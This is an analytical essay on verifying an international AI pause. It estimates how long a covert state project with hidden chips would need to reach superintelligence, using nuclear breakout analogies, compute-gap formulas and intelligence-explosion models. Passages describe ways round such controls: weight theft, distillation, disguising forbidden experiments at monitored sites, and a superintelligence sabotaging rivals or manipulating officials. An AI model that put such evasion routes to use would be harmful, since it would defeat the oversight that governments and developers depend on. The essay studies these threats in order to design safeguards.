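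In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) modelled a leader and a follower whose gaps in technology, deployment and hardware affect one another. He ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions. In some, the follower catches up through imitation and investment. In others, the feedback between the gaps passes a critical strength and a modest lead grows into dominance. Rapid self-improvement by AI could cause this, but so could wide deployment, which generates data and pays for more hardware. The model assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and that nobody loses control of it, so its results are possibilities rather than forecasts. Still, they suggest that a state could gain a lasting advantage under a capability ceiling by deploying permitted AI faster than its rivals.

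An inspector could hardly certify that a state had reached this end point. The advantage depends on what rivals have, including whether their nuclear forces would survive an attack, and it may become clear only when someone uses it. Sytsma recommends watching for the moment when gaps start to widen on their own. That is sensible advice for economists, but it would make a poor treaty trigger because governments would argue over the statistics. Breakout time measured this way could be long if dominance requires years of growth, or short if one breakthrough in sensing is enough.

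### Help with mass casualties

A model might also be dangerous because it could help a small group make a biological weapon. Scher and colleagues suggest that attacking with such weapons may be cheap and defending against them infeasible. A proposal to hold breakout time at two to three years includes this ability as an end point, alongside AI that can improve itself without people.

The ability to kill millions of people fits awkwardly into a breakout calculation about states. The United States and China already have it through their nuclear weapons, so neither would run a secret AI project to gain it. The danger comes mostly from individuals who obtain a capable model because someone publishes, leaks or steals its weights. They may only need to run the model or retrain it slightly, which takes far less compute than building one.

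Developers can test parts of a model's mass-casualty ability, for example by measuring whether it helps beginners plan difficult laboratory work. They cannot test all of it, and people will disagree about how much a high score means when the user still needs materials and practice. If a model that anyone can download already has this ability, breakout time is zero for a person with the right equipment, and no ban on training will lengthen it. An agreement would then have to control running models as well as training them. Mass-casualty ability is therefore more useful as a reason to lower the ceiling and guard model weights than as the point against which to measure a rival government's progress.

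### Uranium and models

The nuclear comparison holds up fairly well for the equipment. Like centrifuges, advanced chips are hard to make and come from a concentrated supply chain that governments can watch. The comparison holds up less well for what the equipment produces.

Each kilogram of weapons-grade uranium takes the same amount of separative work, and finished uranium doesn't make the centrifuges spin faster. But AI models help people write code, run experiments and train the next model. Suppose, for illustration, that the path to a forbidden capability has five equal stages, which take 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 months. A ceiling three-fifths of the way along would leave a breakout time of 3 months out of the original 31, and a ceiling one stage higher would leave only 1 month. Centrifuges running at a constant rate would still need two-fifths of the total time after doing three-fifths of the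 work.

Nobody knows whether AI progress speeds up as sharply as uranium enrichment does, and nobody can measure how far a developer has come towards breakout. Inspectors can measure progress towards a bomb against the IAEA's significant quantity, which is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent benchmark. Full marks on mathematics and programming exams would not show whether a model could win a war.

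Training compute is the closest equivalent in AI to a kilogram of fissile material, since inspectors can count operations. The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, which is less than some strong 2025 models used. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, then after about 15 months a run at the limit would match what now takes four times as much compute. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on arms control and AI, adds that models can gain new abilities without a new training run by reasoning longer over a question. A limit on training compute would not cover those gains.

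Governments could set a compute limit by convention, as with the significant quantity for uranium, but they would have to err on the low side by much more and lower the limit as methods improved. Some experts think 7 kg of uranium would be enough for a small explosion, and the Iran deal's calculations worked anyway. But the disputed range for uranium spans a factor of about four, whereas Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities.

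The third difference is what happens after the first success. A country that has made one bomb must repeat most of the enrichment to make a second, but a developer needs to train a model only once. After that, the developer, a thief or a defector can copy the weights. Inspectors who found 25 kg of secret uranium could take it away and set the programme back by most of a year, but if they found a forbidden model, they could never be sure they had found every copy. Daley concludes that a regime which detects a run only after the model exists and someone has copied it "provides information, not a warning".

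A breach could be partly reversed, because a model needs chips to run. A state that kept the weights but lost its data centres to strikes or seizures could run far fewer copies, which might reduce its advantage. But it would keep the part that is hardest to obtain, and could start again wherever it found enough chips.

### Would a secret superintelligence need factories?

Model weights in a hidden data centre may not be enough for a cheating state to dominate its rivals, just as a stockpile of enriched uranium is not yet a weapon. The state might also need to build robots, drones and weapons in large numbers, which would give its rivals more time and a second chance to notice the cheating.

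Even enthusiasts for a race describe a large industrial build-up. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that "no godlike advances are necessary" for a decisive military advantage. He imagined rapidly multiplying robot factories producing millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones, leaving older militaries hopelessly outclassed "within a matter of years". Factories on that scale would show up in satellite images, power use and orders for materials. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Forethought researchers Davidson and MacAskill, the industrial explosion starts with AI directing human workers, then moves to self-reproducing machines, and ends with atomic-scale manufacturing. The first phase would be hard to run in secret because it depends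 on existing factories and large numbers of people.

On this view, the cheater also has trouble profiting from its AI without revealing it. It can't sell the model's services abroad, and if it suddenly produces remarkable machines, other governments will ask where the designs came from. Sytsma's simulations offer some support for this view, since in them a follower can delay or avoid dominance that comes from deployment and investment if it acts while the gap is small.

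A superintelligence might give its owner an immediate advantage because it could act against rivals without first building factories. It might break into their computer networks, manipulate their officials or sabotage their AI projects. Scher and colleagues worry about entirely new technologies, such as advanced nanotechnology and new methods of psychological manipulation. A superintelligence might also help its owner hide the construction of factories. If the physical economy could eventually double in weeks, as Forethought thinks plausible, even a visible build-up might be too quick for a diplomatic response. Sytsma found that dominance driven by an intelligence explosion generally resists intervention once it is under way.

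What a cheater could do with a secret model also depends on the surrounding economy. In Plan A, the world is already full of robots and data centres, and output grows by about 85% a year in the early 2030s. Someone with a secret, stronger model could try to put that equipment to military use instead of building it from nothing. In a world that had dismantled most of its chips, a cheater would have far less industry to take over, and any new industry would stand out. But the cheater's rivals would have no comparable AI to defend themselves with, so a small secret project could matter more.

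Suppose the other parties have convincing evidence of a hypothetical project after 12 months and need 8 more to stop it. Whether they stop it before breakout depends on what counts as breakout.

| End point | Months from the start | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research | 18 | −2 |
| Superintelligence | 24 | +4 |
| Decisive advantage after an industrial build-up | 42 | +22 |

The bottom row, which will tempt governments that want an agreement, could overstate how much time they have to respond. If inspectors miss the training and notice only the new factories, in month 30, an eight-month response would finish in month 38, four months early. But the eight-month estimate was for shutting down a data centre whose owner had no superintelligence. If the owner has one and uses it to plan its defences, the response could easily take longer or fail.

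Inspectors at Iran's declared plants could watch the enrichment that a bomb depended on. A covert AI project, however, would do the hidden part first, and by the time there were factories to photograph, the weights would exist and copies could be anywhere. It therefore seems wiser to count breakout time only up to superintelligence, or up to automated research for those who expect rapid progress from there, and to treat the time any later build-up takes as a reserve in case detection fails.

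People who mainly fear losing control of the AI have another reason to leave the build-up out of the definition of breakout. A misaligned superintelligence is dangerous to its owner from the day it runs, even if the owner has not started building drones.

### Parity and monopoly

The choice of end point also affects who would sign. Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, calls the analogy with arms control "methodological, not strategic". Arms control offers useful methods for deciding what to observe, how much access to allow and how much uncertainty to tolerate. But some nuclear agreements rested on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability. More warheads would not have freed either superpower from the other's retaliation, so neither gave up much by accepting a cap.

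In AI, a large enough lead might bring lasting dominance. If so, the leading state would give up a great deal by stopping, and even an agreement that only provides warning of large training runs would weaken its position. A state that is behind might welcome such an agreement, but Daley thinks the leader would have no incentive to join. He expects monitoring to be attractive only if neither side is confident that a lead would last.

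This is a difficulty for supporters of a pause who stress decisive advantage, because the more convincing they are about that advantage, the more reason they give the leader to pursue it. Katzke and Futerman (2024) reply in *The Manhattan Trap* that the same assumptions make racing dangerous for the leader too. If superintelligence would give one state a decisive military advantage, its rivals have strong reasons to go to war before it gets there, and a hurried project is also more likely to lose control of what it builds. A leader who took both dangers seriously might prefer a verified halt to a race it was winning.

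Fear of losing control gives the leader a better reason to sign, because superintelligence that nobody can control would benefit no one. But that fear does not remove the motive to cheat. Two governments that both feared superintelligence would agree on a lower ceiling, and each could still gain by secretly going slightly above it.

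## How long a hidden project with few chips would need

The AI Futures Project published the most developed estimate of a covert project's breakout time in an analysis attached to *AI 2040*. In one branch of the story, China signs the Plan A agreement and breaks it with chips it hid beforehand. The covert project takes more than a decade to reach superintelligence, even though the leading companies are only about a year away when the deal begins. The result depends mostly on how many chips the cheater can hide and how much research slows down with so few. What the cheater can learn from legal research matters nearly as much.

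### How many chips could stay hidden

According to the analysis, a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The estimate assumes that the United States carries out Plan A's policies well. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* follow-up, a list of open research questions published the day after the scenario, calls the modelling a best guess and says that many on the team had different intuitions.

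People who discuss the plan also cite 500,000 H100e, 1.5 million H100e and 1.5% of all chips. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, so 1.5% would be roughly 3 million H100e.

| Figure | H100e | Share of 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the interval | 200,000 | 0.1% |
| Covert project in the story | 500,000 | 0.25% |
| Median estimate of what a cheater could hide | 1.5 million | 0.75% |
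| High end of the interval | 2.8 million | 1.4% |
| Chips that tracing would miss | 3 million | 1.5% |

The median, 1.5 million chips, is three times the figure in the story. The AI Futures Project notes that this number does not account for detection. This seems to mean that a cheater could divert that many chips but would be more likely to be caught, so a project that stays hidden is probably smaller.

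The 1.5% comes from Scott Alexander's summary on Astral Codex Ten, in which the two governments trace 98.5% of existing chips. It is just above the top of the interval, so it is closer to a worst case than to a central guess. Alexander also applies the percentage to China's chips alone, which would make the hidden stock much smaller. If China held a tenth of the world's compute, 1.5% of its share would be 300,000 H100e. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* gives a similar figure, with about 99% of AI compute in large data centres that governments could declare. Not all of the other 1% would be hidden, since many owners of small clusters would presumably register them.

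The story's 500,000 H100e is a small number of chips by 2029 standards, but at the 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen H100s, it would cost nearly $16 billion, which almost no one except states and the largest companies could afford. Running at full theoretical speed, these chips would perform 10^24 operations, the MIRI draft's limit for a single training run, in 34 minutes.

### A year's work in fourteen years

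In the discussion the AI Futures Project opened on Plan A, one reader was baffled by how slowly the covert project advances in this branch of the story. The pause takes full effect early in 2030, and a race would have produced superintelligence in 2031. Yet by the reader's reckoning, the covert project reaches the level of top human experts only in about 2043, and superintelligence in 2044. The reader asked why one year of work should take more than ten, especially when Plan A makes companies publish nearly all their algorithms. By then, AI just short of the top human level would also be a mainstream technology, so the cheater would seem to have only a small gap left to close.

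The project argued that compute is a key driver of progress and that the cheater would have very little of it. The cheater would have about 500,000 H100e, compared with 200 million for legal companies, which would use roughly half of theirs for AI research and development.

An estimate that an AI capability is "a year away" describes how fast the whole industry would reach it using all its chips. A project with fewer chips needs longer. In uranium enrichment, a plant with 200 times fewer centrifuges takes 200 times as long. If AI development scaled the same way, a covert project with 200 times less compute would need 200 years.

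AI research probably slows by less than that. Researchers with few chips would run their most promising experiments first and skip the rest, and they can still think, read and write code. A simple way to represent this is to let research speed vary with compute raised to some power:

**time needed = time at full speed × (compute gap)^a**

The compute gap is how many times more compute the comparison has than the hidden project. The exponent a is between 0 and 1. At 0, chips make no difference to the speed of research, and at 1, research speed is proportional to compute, as in enrichment. This illustration is much cruder than the project's own model. Half of 200 million H100e is 200 times the hidden project's 500,000, so a year's work at the larger amount would take the hidden project about 5 years at an exponent of 0.3, 14 years at 0.5 and 41 years at 0.7.

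The project estimates that a tenth of the research compute would make the intelligence explosion about six times slower, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. This implies an exponent of 0.78, with a range from 0.54 to 0.90. The table shows how many years one year's work would take, with the central value in the last column.

| Compute gap | a = 0.3 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.7 | a = 0.78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
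| 30 times | 3 | 5 | 11 | 14 |
| 67 times (1.5 million hidden H100e) | 4 | 8 | 19 | 26 |
| 200 times (500,000 hidden H100e) | 5 | 14 | 41 | 62 |

The 62 years in the bottom right cell is far too long to fit the story, probably because a 200-fold gap is the wrong comparison. It sets the covert project against the research compute of the entire industry, but rival companies duplicate much of one another's work, and the leading company alone might have reached superintelligence almost as soon as all of them together. The plan's makers have also described the covert project as having about 30 times less compute than the leading labs had before the deal. With a 30-fold gap, the central exponent gives 14 years, which is what the reader worked out from the story. The match may be partly luck, since the full model has many more parts.

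Fourteen years is also only a central estimate, and the test should be based on the fastest plausible cheater. At the fast end of the project's own range, a 30-fold gap means about 6 years. If the 30-fold gap describes a project with 500,000 H100e, one that hid the median 1.5 million would face only a 10-fold gap. It would then need 6 years at the central exponent and 3.5 at the fast end. That is much less reassuring than "more than a decade", although it would still leave the other parties time to respond if they noticed within a year or two.

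The project's modelling allows for fast cheaters. The project estimates a roughly 10% chance that a covert AI effort reaches the level of top human experts before 2040 without detection, and a roughly 50% chance that the agreement itself dissolves or degrades badly by then.

They also say that the start date matters a lot. In the story, the agreement begins about a year before AI can fully automate coding, and they find covert projects much more worrying if it begins after that point. Part of the reason is that the formula multiplies the time needed for the remaining work by the slowdown. If the parties stopped only three months short of superintelligence, a 14-fold slowdown would give a cheater a breakout time of three and a half years.

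### What is known about the exponent

There is little direct evidence on how long a hidden project with few chips would need. Over the past decade AI companies have acquired more chips, hired more researchers and found better methods at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the progress came from each. The AI Futures Project is uncertain how much AI progress would slow, mostly because it is uncertain how fast AI software is improving now. It lists as an open question how much that improvement would slow if governments banned only large experiments.

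The best reason to expect a high exponent is that many methods can be shown to work only at large scale. A change to the training recipe that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so researchers have to test it in runs close to full size, and a covert project has enough chips for only a few of those. One participant in the AI Futures Project discussion estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale or compute. They gave no source, so the figure is best treated as an informed guess.

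The final training run would also take longer, because with a fixed method its length is inversely proportional to the number of chips. If a leading company could train a superintelligence in three months, a project with a thirtieth of the chips would need seven and a half years for the same run. To finish sooner, it would have to find more efficient methods first or accept a weaker model.

Chinese companies offer some evidence for a low exponent. They have had far less compute than American ones, yet Scher and colleagues estimated that one of them would catch up within about six months if only the United States paused. If speed were nearly proportional to compute, the gap should be larger. But Chinese companies can also stay close by copying, since they read American papers and study American products, so their progress doesn't separate the effect of compute from the effect of leakage. It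 still suggests that a covert project with access to other people's results could do better than its chips alone would imply.

The six-for-ten figure may also apply to only part of a covert project's work. It describes an intelligence explosion, when chips run both the AI researchers and their experiments. At the start, a covert project would depend on human scientists, so cutting its chips would reduce its experiments but not its staff. The exponent for that period is probably lower.

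The AI Futures Project's reply to a different plan, which was to destroy the chip industry, points in this direction. It imagined a covert project with 100,000 chips that by 2040 had made its methods ten to a hundred times more efficient than in 2030 and was a few years from fully automating AI research. At the threefold yearly gain cited earlier for the MIRI draft, the whole industry would take two to four years to improve that much, so the imagined project was working at between a fifth and two-fifths of the industry's speed. The six-for-ten rule would put so small a project at a fiftieth of the industry's speed or less.

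This was an offhand example, and the project said it wasn't obvious how such a situation would go. Still, the two figures differ by a factor of at least ten, and both come from the people who have studied the question most. An agreement designed around a breakout time of fourteen years would therefore rest on an uncertain estimate.

Another weakness of any such formula is that it must be extrapolated far beyond the cases people have observed. Companies have some experience of working with half or a tenth of the chips they wanted, but nobody has seen a frontier research programme run on a two-hundredth. Below some point, whole lines of research might become impossible rather than just slow.

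### Chips that wear out

One critic of Plan A pointed out in the AI Futures Project discussion that AI chips probably tend to break after about five years of use. A covert project with a breakout time of fourteen years would therefore need to replace its stock more than once. That would be difficult because auditors in the factories would follow every new chip to a declared site.

Suppose hidden chips fail at a steady rate, last five years on average, and can't be replaced. With a 200-fold gap and an exponent of 0.5, the project completes a fourteenth of the work in its first year. Its research slows by almost 10% a year as the chips fail, so it never completes more than about 70% of the work.

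The cheater could limit the effect of chip failures. It could keep some chips switched off as spares, although each spare would slow the work in the early years. Chips might last longer than five years if technicians run them gently and repair them. A state with its own chip industry might also try to build a small secret factory, but this is difficult and would give the other parties something else to find. Chip failures are therefore a real advantage for the honest parties only if the project is slow to begin with. On the same assumptions, a project that would take four years with every chip working would still finish in about five.

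### What the project could learn from legal research

The calculation so far assumes that the covert project works alone. Under Plan A, however, companies publish their research, and even under a stricter agreement some research would leak. A covert project would then combine its own slow progress with any outside research it could use.

The next table extends the example with the 200-fold gap and the exponent of 0.5 to cases where legal research continues at some fraction of its old speed and the hidden project can use some or all of the results.

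| Speed of legal research | Share the project can use | Years for a year's work |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | – | 14 |
| A tenth of the old speed | Half | 8 |
| A tenth of the old speed | All | 6 |
| Half the old speed | Half | 3 |
| Half the old speed | All | Under 2 |

Leakage soon contributes more to progress than the project's own work. In the last row, the project's own chips account for about an eighth of the progress. If the exponent is high, its own work adds almost nothing, and breakout time depends nearly entirely on what others publish. A small flow of leaked methods would also cut the 62 years in the earlier table to about the 14 in the story.

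If methods kept becoming three times as efficient each year and the covert project got every improvement, its 500,000 H100e could do after just under five years what 100 million H100e could do at the start.

Plan A would get most of its permitted progress from more compute instead of better algorithms because, as the AI Futures Project puts it, "Algorithms diffuse to covert projects, but compute doesn't." If a legal company builds a stronger model by using ten times the chips, a covert project learns nothing it can use. This keeps the legal AIs well ahead of the covert project's, though it doesn't slow the covert project in absolute terms.

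A new model architecture can be described in a short paper, but large collections of training tasks, or software tuned to a particular kind of chip, are much harder to copy from a description. The project would like governments to reward research into techniques that work only at large scale, because those would help companies that follow the agreement without helping a cheater with few chips.

Compulsory publication should also slow research, since a company has less reason to pay for a discovery that its rivals will read at once. Critics doubt that this effect is strong, because researchers like to publish and much of the field's progress, including the transformer, came from companies giving results away. According to a participant in the AI Futures Project discussion, Romeo Dean of the project accepted this point on a podcast and said that the "load-bearing part of the algorithmic slowdown"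 has to come from regulation.

Whether regulators could manage it is disputed. In one critic's scenario, an Indian company publishes a paper about a dataset that makes its AI smoother to use, and the model also seems slightly cleverer. The American regulator has 200 staff and a long queue of other complaints, and by the time it has spoken to its Indian counterpart, several companies have copied the technique. Nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over a small improvement, so the technique stays in use. The critic expected such a system to slow progress by no more than a factor of two, the speed in the last two rows of the table. That would cut the covert project's breakout time from fourteen years to three or less.

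The most serious weakness in the estimate seems to be that the rules would have to hold legal algorithmic progress to something like a tenth of its old speed for many years, and every lapse would help the cheater with no effort on its part. The critic would put more trust in controlling chips and the machines that make them, because those are physical objects. A contributor to the plan from Lightcone, an organisation that worked on the scenario, similarly thinks that heavy restrictions on the supply of compute could provide 15 to 30 years on their own in many cases. The AI Futures Project names limits on overall compute as the fallback if regulating algorithms proves unworkable.

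### Stolen and imitated models

A covert project could save far more time by obtaining a finished model. By the reader's estimate, the project in the story spends about thirteen of its fourteen years reaching the level of top human experts and only about one year going from there to superintelligence. Legal companies would have AI at the level of top human experts from the mid-2030s, so a project that stole the weights would have roughly one year of work left instead of fourteen.

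Plan A therefore depends on weights being hard to steal. In the story, the two countries quickly become confident in their security and resume training in January 2030. The AI Futures Project says this date could slip without harming the plan, since the parties could stay paused until they were satisfied. But the plan only works if they eventually agree on whether theft is possible, which could be hard because a successful thief would have strong reason to hide it.

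The cheater could also use a legal model as an ordinary customer. It might ask the model to help with forbidden research, which Plan A tries to prevent by monitoring how people use the most capable systems. Or it might use distillation, which means collecting large numbers of the model's answers and training its own model to imitate them. This transfers some of the stronger model's ability without requiring access to its weights. How much it transfers is unclear, and the project behind Plan A lists finding better ways to limit the gain as an open problem.

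One commenter, citing a footnote in Plan A's transparency section, noted that a cheater could disguise forbidden experiments as ordinary ones at monitored sites and conceal the meaningful results in harmless-looking data. The commenter wanted measured limits on how much research could get through this way. Plan A states its confidence in the chip count as a percentage but gives no comparable figure for its monitoring of what people do with the models. Any research hidden this way would in effect add legal chips to the covert project's total, so the compute gap could be smaller than a count of hidden chips suggests.

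### The chance of a much more efficient method

All of these estimates assume that AI will keep needing enormous amounts of compute. A reader of the AI Futures Project's follow-up post questioned this by comparing AI with the human brain. On one common estimate, a brain does about a million billion operations a second, roughly what a single H100 can do. The story's covert project would then have the raw processing power of half a million brains. If it found an algorithm as efficient as the brain's, the reader argued, it could run a simulated mind at a hundred times normal speed, giving it 25 years of experience in three months, and then train copies in thousands of specialities.

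The plan's makers replied that sudden improvements like this, which need far less compute than the leading companies use, have been rare. People have long thought about brain-like designs without success, which is some evidence that the problem is hard. The makers would worry more if Plan A increased effort on such designs, and they allowed that progress in neuroscience might make the problem easier.

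Plan A might well bring about that progress. By the mid-2030s in that plan, vast numbers of AIs at the level of top human experts are working on medicine and most other problems, and they would very likely study the brain too. The past record comes from a world with perhaps tens of thousands of capable AI researchers, so it may be a poor guide to a world with millions of artificial ones, even if the rules steer them away from AI design.

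Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, disagrees with the plan's makers more fundamentally. He thinks human-level AI will come from researchers who experiment with small models and publish what they find. Once the right approach is public, he expects tens of thousands of actors around the world to be able to train a superintelligence from scratch. If he is right, the exponent for the research that matters is close to zero, and a covert project with 500,000 H100e would have more chips than it needs, as would many organisations not monitored under any treaty.

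Long breakout times warrant caution even if such a discovery is unlikely, because a slow project has many years in which to make it. If the chance of finding a method that makes hidden chips enough were 2% a year, it would add up to about one in four over fourteen years. A tenfold gain in efficiency would help the project as much as ten times the chips. With the 200-fold gap and an exponent of 0.5, it would cut the breakout time from fourteen years to about four and a half if it came at the start.

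One commenter concluded from this that an agreement should restrict the spread of AI research itself, with security clearances for researchers and penalties for disclosure, as governments have long done with nuclear weapons. The AI Futures Project was open to the idea if the political will existed, but worried that it would harm free speech and that public debate would suffer if outsiders could no longer check companies' safety claims.

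Secrecy would also not keep a very efficient algorithm from either government, because the proposal would put Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Each government could then run the algorithm on a modest number of chips without the other knowing. The compute gap would no longer give any protection, and the agreement would last only as long as both governments were too afraid of superintelligence to build it in secret. The commenter who proposed the restrictions accepted this, and hoped mainly to delay the algorithm's discovery.

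## How automated AI research shortens breakout time

Having few chips handicaps a covert project, and the simplest estimates treat that handicap as constant. But it may shrink over time if AI systems do the research. Each software improvement lets the project run more or better AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers then look for the next improvement.

### Researchers that run on chips

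Few people can do frontier AI research, and a secret project can recruit only some of them without attracting notice. A model that can do their work removes this limit, because the project can run as many copies as its chips allow.

A rough calculation suggests that a hidden stock of 500,000 H100e could run the equivalent of 2.5 million researchers. Suppose a model uses a trillion of its weights to produce each token (a word or piece of a word). That takes about two trillion operations, so an H100 would produce nearly 500 tokens a second at full theoretical speed, and perhaps 50 in practice. If a person thinks at the equivalent of 10 tokens a second, one chip does the thinking of five people. The project would have half as many researchers if it kept half of its chips for experiments. A model's tokens may also be much less useful than an expert's. But even if the estimate is a hundred times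 too high, the project would have about as many researchers as now do this work worldwide.

Labour would therefore stop being scarce. Progress would depend on how much harder each improvement is to find than the last, and how far the researchers can get without more chips for experiments.

### When each improvement comes sooner than the last

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out the theory of the software intelligence explosion for Forethought in 2025. AI software gets harder to improve over time because researchers find the easy improvements first. But once AI does all the research, better software also adds research capacity, since the same chips can run more copies of the AI or smarter ones. Progress accelerates if that capacity grows faster than the difficulty of finding further improvements.

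The theory depends on the returns to software research, or r. This is how many times software efficiency (the capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute) doubles each time the total research effort since the start of the field doubles.

Suppose people have put 1,000 researcher-years into AI software. If r is 1, the next three doublings of efficiency take 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 researcher-years. The effort needed doubles each time, but so does the automated workforce, so every doubling takes equally long. If r is 2, the same three doublings take about 410, 590 and 830 researcher-years. The effort needed grows by about 40% each time while the workforce doubles, so each doubling takes about 70% as long as the one before. If r is 0.5, the effort needed quadruples each time while the workforce only doubles, so progress slows.

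For fully automated research on a fixed stock of chips, the general rule is:

**length of one doubling ÷ length of the doubling before it = 2^(1/r − 1)**

The threshold is r = 1. Above it, each doubling comes faster than the last, with no new chips at all.

Researchers estimate r from fields with long records, such as computer vision and chess programs, by comparing growth in effort with growth in efficiency. In a follow-up model for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden used a middle value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. By the rule above, each doubling would take 0.89 times as long as the last at the middle value, 0.61 times at the top of the range and 2.8 times at the bottom, where progress would slow to a near halt after a few doublings. The human researchers in the long records also had growing amounts of compute, so some gains attributed to their effort may have come from chips.

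Davidson and Houlden's model includes a jump in research speed when automation arrives and a limit to how efficient software can become. They estimate about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into that time.

Public discussion is muddled because people use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for different things, as Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham describe in a July note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Some mean any help that AI gives to AI research, which has plainly begun. Others mean help strong enough to keep progress accelerating, which is the condition that r measures. Whitfill and Cunningham think an acceleration could fade for lack of data, training compute, compute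 for running models, or experiments. They did not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Ten doublings

Suppose the forbidden capability requires ten doublings of software efficiency, about a thousandfold improvement, and the first doubling takes 12 months. The table shows how many months all ten doublings take for different ratios between the durations of successive doublings.

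| Each doubling takes | Value of r | All ten | Last five | Last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 times as long as the one before | 3.8 | 30 | 2 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 times as long | 1.5 | 54 | 13 | 4 |
| 0.89 times as long | 1.2 | 75 | 27 | 9 |
| Equally long | 1 | 120 | 60 | 24 |
| 1.1 times as long | 0.9 | 191 | 118 | 54 |

If each doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the one before and all ten take 54 months, a cheater who starts with five already done needs only about 13 months to finish. Suppose the other parties take 9 months to get convincing evidence and 6 more to act. They would act 39 months before a cheater who started from the beginning could finish, but about two months after one who started at the halfway point had finished.

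The closer an agreement's capability ceiling is to full automation of research, the less warning the other parties get. Raising the ceiling by one doubling initially shortens breakout time by 12 months, but near full automation the doublings are so short that almost no breakout time remains.

Governments would also find it hard to learn the ratio in time to react. At a ratio of 0.8, the first two doublings take 21.6 months, compared with 24 without acceleration. Normal variation in the pace of research could easily hide that 2.4-month difference, even though the two paths end more than five years apart.

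A ceiling just short of full automation could be particularly misleading, because companies that obey it would show steady progress and look far from any explosion. If people still have to do a tenth of the work, research can go at most ten times as fast, even when AI does the rest instantly. A cheater who automated the remaining tenth would escape that limit.

The shortest times in the table are probably too short. At a ratio of 0.6, the last two doublings take about ten days in total, but developers usually have to train a new model to make full use of better methods, and a large training run can take months. Better methods can shorten the run, but a project that wanted the most capable model possible would use at least part of the gain to improve the model instead. Training time would slow the end of an explosion more than its beginning. It would probably add weeks or months to the 13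 months at a ratio of 0.8, which might be enough to change whether a response arrives in time.

### Experiments need chips

The most important objection to the theory is that researchers need compute to test their ideas, and a covert project can't get more chips. If experiments already limit progress, even a million automated researchers would spend most of their time waiting for compute.

Economists describe the question with a number called the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can stand in for another. Above 1, plentiful labour can largely make up for scarce compute. Below 1, the scarce input sets a limit that no amount of the other can lift. With labour L and compute C counted relative to their starting amounts, and equal weight on each, a standard formula is:

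**research speed = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1 ÷ elasticity**

The table shows how many times faster research goes as labour grows and compute stays fixed. An elasticity of exactly 1 is a special case in which speed is the square root of labour.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
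| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6 | 32 |
| 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

A limit of this kind could stop an explosion altogether, so that a cheater gets a burst of progress and then stalls. With the same ratio of 0.8, the effort for each doubling grows 1.6-fold while the workforce doubles. If research can never go more than four times as fast as at the start, the first three doublings take about 12, 10 and 8 months. After that the effort keeps growing but the speed doesn't, so the next three take about 12, 20 and 31 months, and the tenth takes about 17 years.

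Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. They fitted two versions of the model. The first counted research compute directly and gave an elasticity of about 2.6, which means labour could easily replace compute. The second accounted for the fact that experiments at the scale of the leading models needed far more compute each year. It gave an elasticity of about zero, which means extra researchers add nothing without extra compute.

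The two results differ because they rest on different assumptions about how large experiments must be. If researchers can learn what they need from small tests, better software reduces the compute each test needs, so the same chips can run more of them and the limit rises as the project advances. If useful tests have to be about as large as the best model, a fixed stock of chips allows only a fixed number of them. Data from four companies are not enough to show which assumption is right, and they end before AI was doing much of the research. A more direct test would be to study a company where AI multiplied research labour while compute kept growing at the same rate.

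### How far automation has gone

Anthropic now comes close to being that company. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic's model Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of its coding tool, Claude Code. Code output per person has risen eightfold.

Research output grows by less than code output. If coding used to take half of a researcher's effort, and coding and thinking can partly replace each other (an elasticity of substitution of 1), eight times the code means about 2.8 times the research. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, coding tools alone more than double the research output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree. One objection is that easier coding lets people try many more ideas without finding good ones any more often.

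Staff estimates of their own productivity are higher but less reliable. In July 2026 METR cited estimates of around fourfold from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model and around twofold from a METR study, and noted that both came with strong cautions. Two months earlier, METR had reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

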